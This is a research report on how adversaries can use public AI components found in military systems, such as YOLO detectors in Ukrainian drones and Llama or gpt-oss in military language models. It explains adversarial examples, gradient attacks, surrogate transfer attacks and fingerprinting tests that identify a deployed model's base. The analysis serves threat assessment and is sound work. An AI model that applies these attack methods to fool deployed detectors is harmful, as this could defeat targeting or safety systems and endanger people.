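# Commercial and open-source components as a source of adversary knowledge about military AI

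## What can an adversary know about an AI model, and why does it matter?

Many military AI systems contain parts that anyone can download. A team that wants software to find vehicles in drone footage usually starts with a published object detector, already trained on a large collection of public photographs, and trains it further on its own footage. This saves a lot of time and money, but it also lets an adversary obtain the same parts, study them for as long as it likes, and use them to prepare camouflage or decoys against a system it has never had access to. How serious this is depends on which facts about a model the adversary needs and how many of them can be learned from the published parts.

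### The layers of a vehicle detector

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. An object detector, for example, takes in an image as a grid of numbers, passes them through layers that multiply and add, and outputs boxes drawn on the image, each with a label and a confidence score. The network's architecture is which layers it has and how they connect. The weights are the numbers by which the layers multiply, often many millions of them. A training program sets the weights by running labelled examples through the network, computing a loss (a single number that grows with the error in the output) and adjusting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

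The developers of a hypothetical drone that detects armoured vehicles on the ground start with a model from YOLO, a family of fast object detectors with public architectures and code. They download weights that someone else trained on everyday photographs. They train these further on public overhead imagery, because vehicles look different from above than in street-level photographs, and then fine-tune them on footage that only they have, of the target vehicles filmed through the drone's own camera. They also write their own code to run before and after the network. The code before the network cuts each frame into tiles, rescales them and corrects the contrast. The code after it discards low-confidence detections, links the rest across frames into tracks, and passes the tracks to an operator.

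| Layer | Content in the invented drone | Can an adversary download it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layout of the YOLO network | Yes |
| Pretrained weights | Numbers learned from everyday photographs | Yes |
| Public training data | Labelled overhead images | Yes |
| Private fine-tuning data | The army's own footage of the vehicles it hunts | No |
| Private processing | Tiling, rescaling, thresholds, tracking | No |

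There is a large supply of material for the downloadable layers. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a common stock of datasets, pretrained models and code libraries that nearly all developers use. ImageNet, the dominant collection of high-resolution pictures, held over 14 million hand-labelled images at the time, and free sets of overhead imagery also exist. Lohn worries that somebody might tamper with this stock. The concern here is that an adversary can read the same material as everyone else.

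A "yes" in the last column can be partial. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes degrees of openness, from a paper with basic technical information to a full release of weights, training data and code. A developer who publishes the weights but discloses nothing about the data has revealed the second layer and withheld the third.

The table has no row for the weights the drone actually flies with. Developers start with the public weights and change them through further training. The backbone is the pretrained part of the model that turns an image into features (numerical descriptions of edges, textures and shapes). If the developers freeze the backbone and train only the last few layers, most of the weights on the drone are identical to the ones available for download. If they fine-tune the whole model, any of the weights may have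 changed, and the adversary has only the public model it was trained from.

The model is also only part of the system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a deployed model as one software component alongside sensors, data storage and other elements. An adversary who knows the model learns little from it about the system's thresholds, any second sensor or the operator.

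### How an attack uses the weights

Knowledge of a model's internals matters because it makes a common weakness of neural networks easier to exploit. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make the output badly wrong. Lohn (2020) demonstrated this in *Hacking AI* with a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown. A common image classifier labelled it "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, the same classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9 percent confidence. Because Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, the attack took at most 20 lines of code and about a second to run.

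An altered input of this kind is an adversarial example, and finding one is an optimisation problem. Write x for the image, y for the right answer, f for the network with its weights w, and L for the loss. The attacker looks for a change d that solves

$$\max_{d}\; L\big(f_w(x+d),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The attacker tries to make the network as wrong as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, as Lohn did, lowers the loss for that answer instead.

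The limit on d can take other forms. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues note in their RAND Corporation study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, that an enemy is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. An adversarial patch, which is a printed or painted pattern, is a more plausible weapon. With a patch, d may be as strong as the ink or paint allows, but only within the patch.

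To find d, the attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one entry for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. For small changes,

$$L(x+d)\;\approx\;L(x)+g\cdot d ,$$

and the best d within the limit is ε·sign(g): push every pixel value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its entry. The loss then rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values, so a great many invisible pushes add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this one-step recipe as the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, the method Lohn used, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one.

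The gradient is where the weights come in. Take the smallest interesting network, with two layers: f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is a simple bend that the network applies to each number in between. The chain rule of calculus gives

$$g = W_1^{\top}\,D\,W_2^{\top}\,e ,$$

where e measures the error at the output and D holds the slopes of σ at W₁x. Both tables of weights stand in the formula, and D depends on W₁ as well. An attacker who has only the architecture knows that two tables belong there and how big they are, but none of the numbers in them. A real detector has far more layers and the same dependence on every one of them.

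### Getting round the missing weights

An attacker who can run inputs through the target model can estimate its gradient from outside by repeatedly changing the input slightly and recording how the scores change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) writes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 for such methods.

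Without queries to the target, the attacker needs a surrogate, which is a model of their own that does roughly the same job and whose weights they can see. The attacker computes the gradient on the surrogate, uses it to build an adversarial example, and tries that example on the target. The example often transfers. The explanation NIST reports is that different models trained for the same task tend to draw overlapping boundaries between their categories, so an image pushed across the boundary in one model has a fair chance of crossing it in another. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, ties success to how closely the surrogate resembles the target and how well the attack generalises beyond the surrogate. Public components matter because a surrogate built from the target's own backbone should resemble the target more closely than one built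 from a guess, though how much more closely has to be tested by experiment.

The limits of transfer matter more to an army than to a laboratory, because a failed attempt can endanger a crew relying on camouflage. Lohn expected the doctored picture of Healy Hall to fool many other classifiers, but thought it would be harder to make them all label it "triceratops". By the same logic, a decoy probably requires more knowledge of the target model than camouflage does, because it has to produce one particular label. Average success rates are also a poor guide to whether any single attempt will work. Arakelyan and colleagues cite 2021 work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example will transfer to an unseen model.

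### Knowledge and access

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. Definitions of grey-box vary. NIST applies the term to an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and also to one who knows the weights but not the training data. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives the examples of an attacker who has only the architecture or one who has similar training data. Arakelyan and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker has at least the weights of the public backbone. By the formula for g, an attacker with those weights can compute a large part of the gradient directly, while one with only the architecture must train a surrogate before computing any gradient.

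Zhang and colleagues place a real enemy somewhere between full knowledge of a model and none. This seems a better starting point than the common view that white-box attacks happen only in the laboratory. *Divided We Fall* (2025), a paper about defences, states that real-world adversaries cannot achieve white-box access, and NIST describes white-box analysis mainly as a worst-case test. The common view is probably right about a complete military model, unless an adversary steals it or captures a drone. But parts of such a model may not be secret, as with three of the five layers in the invented drone.

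Knowing a model's internals is also different from being able to query it, although the term "black-box" is often used for both. NIST lists query access among an attacker's capabilities, separately from knowledge. Suya and colleagues treat it as a separate axis, and they call having no chance to query the target beforehand the most challenging setting.

The distinction matters because much of the civilian research assumes an online service, where the company hides the weights but any customer can submit images and see the results. War tends to reverse this. An army cannot submit images to an enemy drone and collect the scores. It can paint a vehicle, park it in the open and see whether it is attacked, but that test is slow and expensive, and the result depends on the operator and the weather as much as on the detector. The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues makes a similar assumption. Its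 attacker changes physical objects rather than pixels, because altering pixels inside the other side's system would first require breaking into its network, and an intruder with that access could do more serious damage.

Public components give an adversary weights but no queries, while capture can give the opposite. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who has a model on their own hardware, locked inside an encrypted enclave, and can query it without limit but cannot see its weights. A drone recovered intact with its software well protected would be an example.

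### The claim

Arakelyan and colleagues represent a model as a list of the training dataset D, the final weights W, the backbone B with its own pretrained weights W_B, and the tuning method F. They represent an attacker's knowledge as the same list, with asterisks for whatever the attacker doesn't know.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{white-box:}\quad & (D,\;W,\;B(W_B),\;F)\\
\text{backbone only:}\quad & (*,\;*,\;B(W_B),\;*)\\
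\text{black-box:}\quad & (*,\;*,\;*,\;*)
\end{aligned}$$

Near-white-box knowledge is grey-box knowledge that includes the weights of the model's core, leaving only the developers' private additions unknown. For the hypothetical drone, these additions are the army's footage, any changes fine-tuning made to the weights, and the code around the network. The term fits best when the developers froze the core during fine-tuning, because the attacker then has its exact weights. If they fine-tuned the whole model, the attacker has only approximate weights, and whether the term still fits depends on how much the weights changed.

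This report tests the claim that when a military reuses public components, its adversary moves from black-box to near-white-box knowledge without espionage or capture. Lohn imagined an attacker who makes educated guesses about a spy drone's model and then breaks into the company that designed it. If the claim holds, the attacker may be able to guess the core of the model and need the break-in only for the rest. *Mind the Gap* (2024) raises a related concern and argues that governments may need to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks.

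Each step is open to doubt. The military has to be using a public component, and the adversary has to work out which one. Suya and colleagues warn that pretrained models, which attackers of ordinary image classifiers assume are readily available, may not be so in security-critical fields. The knowledge also has to help the adversary do better than an attacker without it. Anyone can train a surrogate model on whatever data is available and hope that attacks on it transfer to the target, so the risk added by reusing public components is only the difference in success between that attack and a better-informed one.

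An enemy might not use gradients to attack a model. Smith and Ingram doubt that real attackers use them, and think that an intruder with access to the system would usually find ordinary hacking more practical. NIST reports a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. A tarpaulin can hide a military object without any knowledge of the model, and Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that there are often cheaper and more practical ways to hide such objects than adversarial attacks.

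## Which public components are found in military AI?

The evidence that militaries reuse public components comes in three grades. The best is usually a statement by the people who build or use a system, although companies have products to sell. The second is an examination of captured hardware, which doesn't depend on the maker's word but tends to show which computer a weapon carried rather than which model ran on it. The weakest is an inference by an analyst or reporter who has good reasons to think a component is in use but cites nobody who has seen it. An adversary also needs specifics. The statement "Ukraine uses open-source vision models" is little help to a Russian engineer choosing a model to practise on, because it doesn't identify which ones Ukraine uses.

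Military AI has been publicly known to use public components since at least 2018, when Google confirmed that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone footage, was using TensorFlow, Google's free library for building neural networks. Developers have built many different networks with TensorFlow, so knowing that Maven used it doesn't reveal the architecture or weights of Maven's networks.

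### Detectors in Ukrainian drones

Most of the public evidence about detectors in combat concerns Ukraine, and much of it comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Her CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly start from existing computer vision models and open-source software, above all for expendable drones, where a custom design would not be worth the cost. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), which is based on the study and an interview with her, reports her more definite finding that most of the algorithms that steer Ukrainian drones autonomously on their final approach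 derive from free open-source models.

These are makers' statements, reported secondhand. They are fairly credible, since makers would impress buyers more by claiming to have written their own algorithms than by saying they downloaded them. But they are vague. The case studies describe at length what each product does but rarely what it was built from. There is also little independent confirmation. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that tracks the war, also traces Ukraine's AI to the commercial sector and open source. But it cites an expert at the Wadhwani AI Center, which is part of CSIS, so it probably repeats the same evidence.

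In this kind of final approach, a pilot chooses the target and the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Bondar could confirm only 10,000 such drones among the nearly two million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, though she told Breaking Defense that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale.

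Ukrainian developers retrain public models on classified footage from the front before using them. They often do this for one sector and one type of drone, because a tank filmed from a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft looks quite different from one filmed by a small attack drone near the ground. According to CSIS, a defence ministry team called Avengers built a "universal military dataset" with common labelling rules. Vetted companies can request the part that matches their drone's altitude, camera and resolution, and they train on it inside a protected government environment. The finished model leaves that environment only in encrypted form.

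The models are also small. A cheap onboard chip cannot run a large network fast enough, and the Avengers team found that several specialised models analysed drone footage more accurately than a single comprehensive one. Small size probably helps an adversary a little, because public detector families come in a few standard sizes and the adversary can rule out the larger ones. Constant retraining makes the adversary's task harder, because the weights may differ between drones on the same day and from one month to the next, even if all the models started from the same download.

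It is uncertain which open-source software Ukraine's visual AI uses. The claim that much of it relies on YOLOv8, a 2023 member of the YOLO family, goes back to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, which makes a weaker claim. Kollen Post, the newspaper's defence industry reporter, wrote that the software behind much of Ukraine's visual AI is "heavy on open sourcing". In the next sentence, he mentioned YOLOv8 as an example of free software that is economical but unlikely to be the best in the world. He gave no source for either point. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, which retold the article, merged the two sentences into a statement that much of this AI relies on open-source software like YOLOv8.

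The reporter inferred this, or perhaps learned it from developers and did not attribute it. The claim is plausible because YOLOv8 is free and fast, and its smaller versions suit small computers. But none of the drone makers in the article says that they use it.

Some AI drones may not contain a public detector. Post describes the targeting on most attack drones as fairly simple machine vision, much like the focus tracking in a good camera. Such software follows the patch of the picture that the pilot marked, and may contain no pretrained weights for an adversary to download. Newer products do use neural networks. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module for small attack drones, showed CSIS a system in which one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Its founder told the Kyiv Independent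 that the module could keep tracking a vehicle passing through shadow, where a lock on a set of pixels would fail. Knowledge of public weights therefore matters more for drones that have to recognise objects than for those that only follow a marked target.

Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Shynkarenko named the exact models behind his target-recognition system, Voron ("Raven"), in Root-Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones*. He used software from Ultralytics, the company that publishes YOLOv8, and trained two standard sizes of the model. The first version used YOLOv8s, the small one, and 2,100 images. The second used YOLOv8m, the medium one, and 13,890 images from his own footage and open sources. It sorts objects into five classes: people, armoured vehicles, light military vehicles, drones, and other vehicles. It reached a mean average precision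 of 0.794. This standard score combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

The article is very weak evidence of what the army flies, because Shynkarenko had tested Voron only on recorded video and had not connected it to a drone. The article also came from a start-up support programme, and the editors decline responsibility for its facts. It does show how easily the information becomes public. Shynkarenko intends to keep the model closed and share it only under non-disclosure agreements, yet he has already published its architecture, size, training software and list of classes.

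Ukrainian military research uses the same detector family. Romanchuk (Романчук), a doctoral student at Lviv Polytechnic, worked on a method that uses YOLO to recognise moving targets in real time, as one part of a fire-control system. This too is a developer's statement about a project rather than about a weapon in service.

ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells a kit the size of a bar of soap that adds automatic target detection to strike drones. It gave CSIS a more detailed account than most. The software was trained on open-source data to recognise infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery, tanks and several other types of target, and it locks on to them from a kilometre away. For flight control, ZIR relies on ArduPilot, a free, public autopilot that hobbyists also use. The account does not identify the detector, which an attacker trying to fool the system with a printed pattern would most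 want to know.

Public components can also be paid products. Skydio, an American drone maker, first developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, then adapted it for military use. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. CSIS notes that its X10D drone mainly serves commercial and public-safety requirements. If the civilian and military versions share recognition software, which the company's account suggests but doesn't establish, an adversary could learn something about the military version by buying the civilian one. It could observe how the model behaves but wouldn't have direct access to the weights.

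### Russian drones taken apart

The evidence on Russia comes mostly from wreckage. Ukrainian engineers have opened many Russian drones and published lists of the parts. These lists repeatedly include the Jetson Orin, a computer module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and machine vision and that costs a few hundred dollars.

Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reported that Ukraine's defence intelligence service had found an Nvidia Jetson module in the V2U, a strike drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The module was inside a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203. The same month, Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reported another Jetson module, along with an infrared camera, in a new series of the long-range Shahed. In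 March 2026, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack*, the intelligence service described Jetson-based modules as part of a Russian effort to add autonomous guidance to the Lancet, a widely used attack drone that an operator normally steers.

Other drones carry even cheaper boards. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian attack drone that the commander of a Ukrainian drone battalion took apart after jamming brought it down. Its operator had forgotten to arm the self-destruct. The drone had an Orange Pi 5, a hobbyist computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that costs $120 to $150 and runs Linux or Android.

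All of this is sound evidence about hardware, but it provides very little evidence about models, because these are general-purpose computers that can run almost any detector that fits in their memory. In two recent finds, similar computers did different jobs. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 were manufactured* describes a jet-powered drone that landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field in early autumn 2026. A Chinese microcomputer called a Coke Pi kept the drone on its route by comparing the view from its camera with reference images in memory, which can be done without a trained network. Ukrainian specialists had earlier found a similar unit in another Russian drone, the Gerbera-2, where it was used to spot interceptors.

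Analysts have also drawn conclusions from missing parts. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that intercepted V2Us lack the communication parts an operator would need, while their computers are powerful enough to run AI software for perception and decisions. Together with the drones' behaviour in flight, these findings make a good case that the V2U picks its own targets, but they do not identify the software it uses to do so.

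Ukrainian investigators came closest to answering this question when they examined a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone's Jetson module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images on it and the drone's code. They said the code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that these included propane tanks. Neither summary names a model.

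The experts described the parts an adversary cannot download, namely the target list and the maps. Someone who can read the code can probably also recognise a well-known detector in it, so Ukraine may know more than it has made public. UNN notes that the intelligence service publishes parts lists partly to build pressure for sanctions. Governments can pursue a chip's manufacturer and dealers, but they have no such target when anyone can download a model. Ukraine also has an obvious reason to keep quiet about a weakness in an enemy weapon.

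How Russia trains its military AI is just as unclear. The Institute for the Study of War argues that Russia still needs a shared system for storing and analysing battlefield data before it can train its drones systematically, something Ukraine largely has in Delta, its network for combining data from drones, satellites and ground sensors. CSIS finds that Russian drone innovation, including the Molniya, tends to start with civilian engineers outside the formal defence industry. These engineers seem especially likely to start with free models, but this is a guess based on their circumstances, and no published examination discussed here confirms it.

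### Language models

Public components are much easier to identify in military language models, because companies advertise what they build on. The American military already commonly used open-source code. A CSIS brief on open models cites Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites that run on software derived from Linux. Open-weight language models extend this practice from code to model weights. A contractor can install one on a closed military network and train it further on classified documents, which is hard to do with a model that exists only on another company's servers.

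Meta's licence for its Llama family of open-weight models at first prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. The same day, Scale AI, a contractor that prepares data and software for the Pentagon, announced a version of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned for military and intelligence work. It named the product Defense Llama, which identifies the base model.

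WIRED reported in 2025 that American military contractors were also turning to Google's Gemma and to gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI had released that August. One of these contractors, EdgeRunner AI, makes assistants that soldiers can run without a network connection. Its 2025 paper, *EdgeRunner 20B*, states that the company started with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two models, and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The paper discloses a lot for a system meant for military users. Anyone can download the exact starting weights, and the paper gives a fair idea of how the company modified them.

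In May 2026 the Pentagon concluded agreements that brought in Nvidia's open Nemotron models and Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models. The Pentagon stated this itself, which is strong evidence that such models are available to American forces. The agreements are weaker evidence about any particular system, because they don't show which office runs which version or what further training it has had. The choice of Nemotron is still interesting because Nvidia publishes much of the training data along with the weights.

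Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama model without permission to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot. Reuters reported on the project in November 2024, citing a Chinese paper from June of that year. The paper's six authors came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions and hold conversations on military subjects. According to Reuters, the fine-tuning used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny fraction of the data used to train such a model originally.

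ChatBIT is the clearest case of an army's researchers naming the foreign model they built on, in this case Meta's Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it once the weights were public. The public weights are also a disadvantage to the Chinese army, because American analysts can download the same model. It is unclear how much this would tell them about a military system in use. The paper shows that researchers built a model, and Reuters found no indication that the army had put it into service.

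Later reports concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also publishes its models' weights. In October 2025 Reuters described research papers, patents and procurement notices that linked its models to Chinese military projects. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented an autonomous military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Norinco was describing its own product and had an incentive to mention a fashionable name. A procurement notice shows what an army wants to buy, and a patent may never lead to a product. DeepSeek's models also vary greatly in size. A vehicle's computer could run only the smaller ones, and an adversary would still have to find out which one it used.

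### Public datasets with military content

MSTAR is probably the best-known public dataset with plainly military content. It comes from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme, which the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the 1990s. It contains radar images of ground vehicles, taken from many angles at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The images were made with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the aircraft's path into a detailed picture and works at night and through cloud. Researchers generally use ten classes of vehicle, including the Soviet-designed T-72 tank and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. They usually train a model on images taken at one downward angle and test it on images taken at a slightly different one.

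The collection is small by modern standards, with roughly 5,000 images in the usual ten-class version, and most of the vehicles stand in the open, so nobody would field a radar seeker trained on it alone. It is indirectly useful to an adversary because few comparable radar images are public. A large share of published work on recognising vehicles by radar therefore uses this collection, and someone preparing a decoy could start from the same images and published networks.

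xView, from 2018, has a military sponsor but mostly civilian content. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American military and intelligence services, released it with the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology firms. It consists of satellite photographs that cover more than 1,400 square kilometres at 30 centimetres per pixel, with about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, such as trucks, cranes, ships, aircraft and buildings. The sponsors published it for a competition to improve object detection from above. That they wanted better detectors is certain. Whether any detector in service learned from these images is something outsiders can only infer.

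A good deal of training material is neither fully public nor secret. Ukrainian companies collect some of their training pictures from social media, according to CSIS, and Breaking Defense describes volunteers searching Telegram for photographs and videos of Russian vehicles. The selection and labels are Ukraine's own, but Russia can see many of the same posts and can photograph its own vehicles from any angle. An adversary may therefore find it easier to assemble similar training data than to steal the private data used in a military detector.

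### The gap between named models and fielded systems

| System | Public component | Grade of evidence | In service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voron, Ukraine | YOLOv8s and YOLOv8m | Developer's statement | No, recorded video only |
| Ukrainian final-approach drones | Open-source vision models, no particular one | Makers' statements, through Bondar | Yes |
| Ukrainian visual AI in general | YOLOv8, as an example | Reporter's inference | Unclear which systems |
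| V2U and Molniya, Russia | No model known; Jetson Orin computer | Examination of hardware | Yes |
| Defense Llama, United States | Llama 3 | Maker's statement | On offer to government users |
| EdgeRunner 20B, United States | gpt-oss-20b | Maker's statement | Not established |
| ChatBIT, China | Llama, 13 billion weights | Developers' paper | No sign of it |

Public evidence about the components of military vision systems is less specific for weapons in use than for prototypes. The developer of an untested prototype gives the exact model and size, while the makers of drones that fly every day mention open-source models only in general terms. Some of this vagueness is deliberate secrecy. Ukrainian officials, for example, refused to discuss the technology in their long-range drones with CSIS. Publicity also skews the sample, since start-ups looking for customers and researchers looking for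 readers have reasons to describe their systems that established arms makers don't have. For the systems with the least public documentation, the published record can't show whether the components are all private, all downloaded or a mix.

Most military programmes do not disclose which base model they use, and the armed forces may not have a full list. CSIS recommended that the Pentagon start collecting data on where its systems use open models, which suggests that nobody there knew at the time.

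## How can an adversary tell which component a system uses?

A downloadable detector helps an adversary only if the adversary knows, or can guess, that the other side uses it. A captured drone or a contractor's stolen files may reveal which detector the other side uses, but neither is easy to get. An adversary can also read what developers publish, infer the model from how a system behaves, or prepare an attack that works on several likely models.

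### What developers give away

Besides the interviews and papers in which start-ups and researchers describe their systems, an adversary can use more routine sources. A job advertisement may list experience with the software a team already uses, and staff at a trade show may answer technical questions from anyone who looks like a customer. A procurement notice probably reveals less about the model, but it can specify the computer, the weight and the power supply, which limits which models the system can run.

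In a single interview about Voron, the Ukrainian target-recognition prototype, Shynkarenko told Root-Nation which two YOLOv8 models he used and how he trained them. He ran 100 passes through his images on a T4 graphics processor, which Google's Colab service let him use for free. The larger model took a little over seven hours. A Russian engineer could also do this for free, using other pictures and the same five labels, to build a surrogate with Voron's architecture, size and length of training.

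The surrogate's weights would still differ from Voron's, because Shynkarenko has not released his images. He did not say whether he started from Ultralytics' published weights, but he probably did, because he had fewer than 14,000 images. He also did not give the confidence threshold or name the computer that would run the model on a drone. The information will also go out of date, because he plans a version for thermal cameras. A pattern that works through its colours would probably not affect those cameras.

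Licence terms seem to be another source of disclosures. Ultralytics offers YOLO for free under the AGPL-3.0, a licence meant to keep modified software open. According to Ultralytics' *License YOLO*, this suits users who are comfortable publishing their entire project. Ultralytics says this can include government research if the team discloses the project completely. Anyone who wants to keep a project closed has to buy an Enterprise License. In *YOLOv11 AGPL License for On-Premises Use*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer asked whether he could avoid paying by giving his client the full source code. He was told he would have to publish everything, including the training scripts and the trained weights.

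If that is right, a contractor who put the free version in a weapon would have to publish the weapon's weights. Others read the licence more narrowly. Albumentations, which offers image software under the AGPL, warns that the licence does not automatically extend to every file in a project. CytoCV, a free program under the same licence, explains that people must share the source code when they distribute a modified version or let others use it over a network. On that reading, the contractor would have to give the code to the army that receives the drones, but not to the public.

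In practice, an adversary can probably learn little from the licence. A contractor can pay for a licence that lets it keep its code secret, and an older commercial licence from Ultralytics let customers use the software for any purpose. A wartime developer can also ignore the terms, since an army is unlikely to publish its targeting software in response to a copyright complaint.

### Fingerprinting vision models

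A model's answers can reveal its origin even if its developers never mention it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, developed a test for image classifiers. They call the public pretrained model the teacher and the model that someone builds on it the student. For each candidate teacher, the tester takes an ordinary photograph x and searches for a second image x′ that produces the same features:

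$$x'=\arg\min_{\tilde x}\;\|F_T(\tilde x)-F_T(x)\|_2 ,$$

where F_T stands for the candidate's feature-extracting layers. To a person, x′ often looks like noise. But if the student contains those layers, its private final layers receive nearly the same features from both images and usually give them the same label. A student built on a different teacher is more likely to give two different labels. The tester sends many such pairs and picks the candidate with the highest share of matching labels.

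Chen and colleagues built 126 student models from seven public teacher models, kept the teachers' layers frozen, and let the tester see only the top label for each image. The test identified the right teacher every time with 50 image pairs per candidate (700 queries), and 95 percent of the time with ten pairs per candidate (140 queries). Two of the teachers had the same architecture but came from different publishers, so the test can identify a particular set of weights as well as a type of network.

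These conditions were favourable because the tester knew how the student prepared its input images and the right teacher was on the list. When Chen and colleagues tried 18 students of a teacher that was not on the list, the test wrongly named a teacher for five of them. The test is also less reliable when a model has few labels, because two unrelated images then often get the same label by chance. On students that only told dogs from cats, pairs made for one teacher matched 66 to 86 percent of the time, even though the students came from a close relative of that teacher. On students with 100 labels, the figure was 4 to 13 percent. A military detector with five labels, like Voron, would be closer to the two-label case.

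Fine-tuning the teacher's layers also tended to make the test less accurate, and so did small changes to the input. When the researchers randomly cropped each image slightly and rescaled it, correct identifications fell from all 21 to 13. A drone that cuts its video into tiles and rescales them might disrupt the test similarly.

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, tried a related attack on 18 classifiers with frozen backbones. Checking six candidates took about 310 queries to each classifier. The attack identified the right backbone for 16 classifiers and gave no answer for the other two. Some of these successes rest on thin evidence, because the method picks whichever candidate stands out, however low its score. For one classifier of food pictures, the chosen backbone matched on only one of 50 test images, and the other candidates matched on none. When Fu and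 colleagues removed the right backbone from the list in six cases, the attack picked a wrong one once, although they write that it never does so, even when the right one is missing.

Neither test works on an enemy drone in flight, because the adversary cannot query it. An engineer could run either test on a captured drone that still works by feeding it image files through the camera's connector. But the engineer may also be able to copy the drone's model file and compare it directly with public weights. Fingerprinting would then be useful mainly when the file is encrypted, or for testing a civilian product that shares its recognition software with a military one.

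### Tracing language models

Researchers can trace a language model to its base in much the same way. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and compare the next token (a word or piece of a word) that each predicts. For T prompts, the similarity of a base model f and a suspected descendant g is the share of prompts on which they agree:

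$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big].$$

Fine-tuned models usually agree with their parent more often than with unrelated models. The test therefore reports a link only if the candidate's similarity is significantly higher than that of every other model in a comparison group.

The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters. Of the links it reported, 90 to 95 percent were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real links. The method needed 3,000 prompts, or about 500 when the researchers chose prompts on which models tend to disagree. The same prompts work for every candidate, so adding candidates requires no extra queries to the target.

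But agreement on single tokens can drop sharply when the base model continues raw text and its descendant answers through a chat format, which is common. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice questions in *Stemma* to avoid this problem. For each base model, they pick 40 questions that it consistently gets wrong and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. This is like catching a student who copied an exam by looking for shared mistakes. They ask each question with its options in four different orders, which makes 160 queries per candidate, plus some preliminary queries to find a format that the suspected descendant answers reliably.

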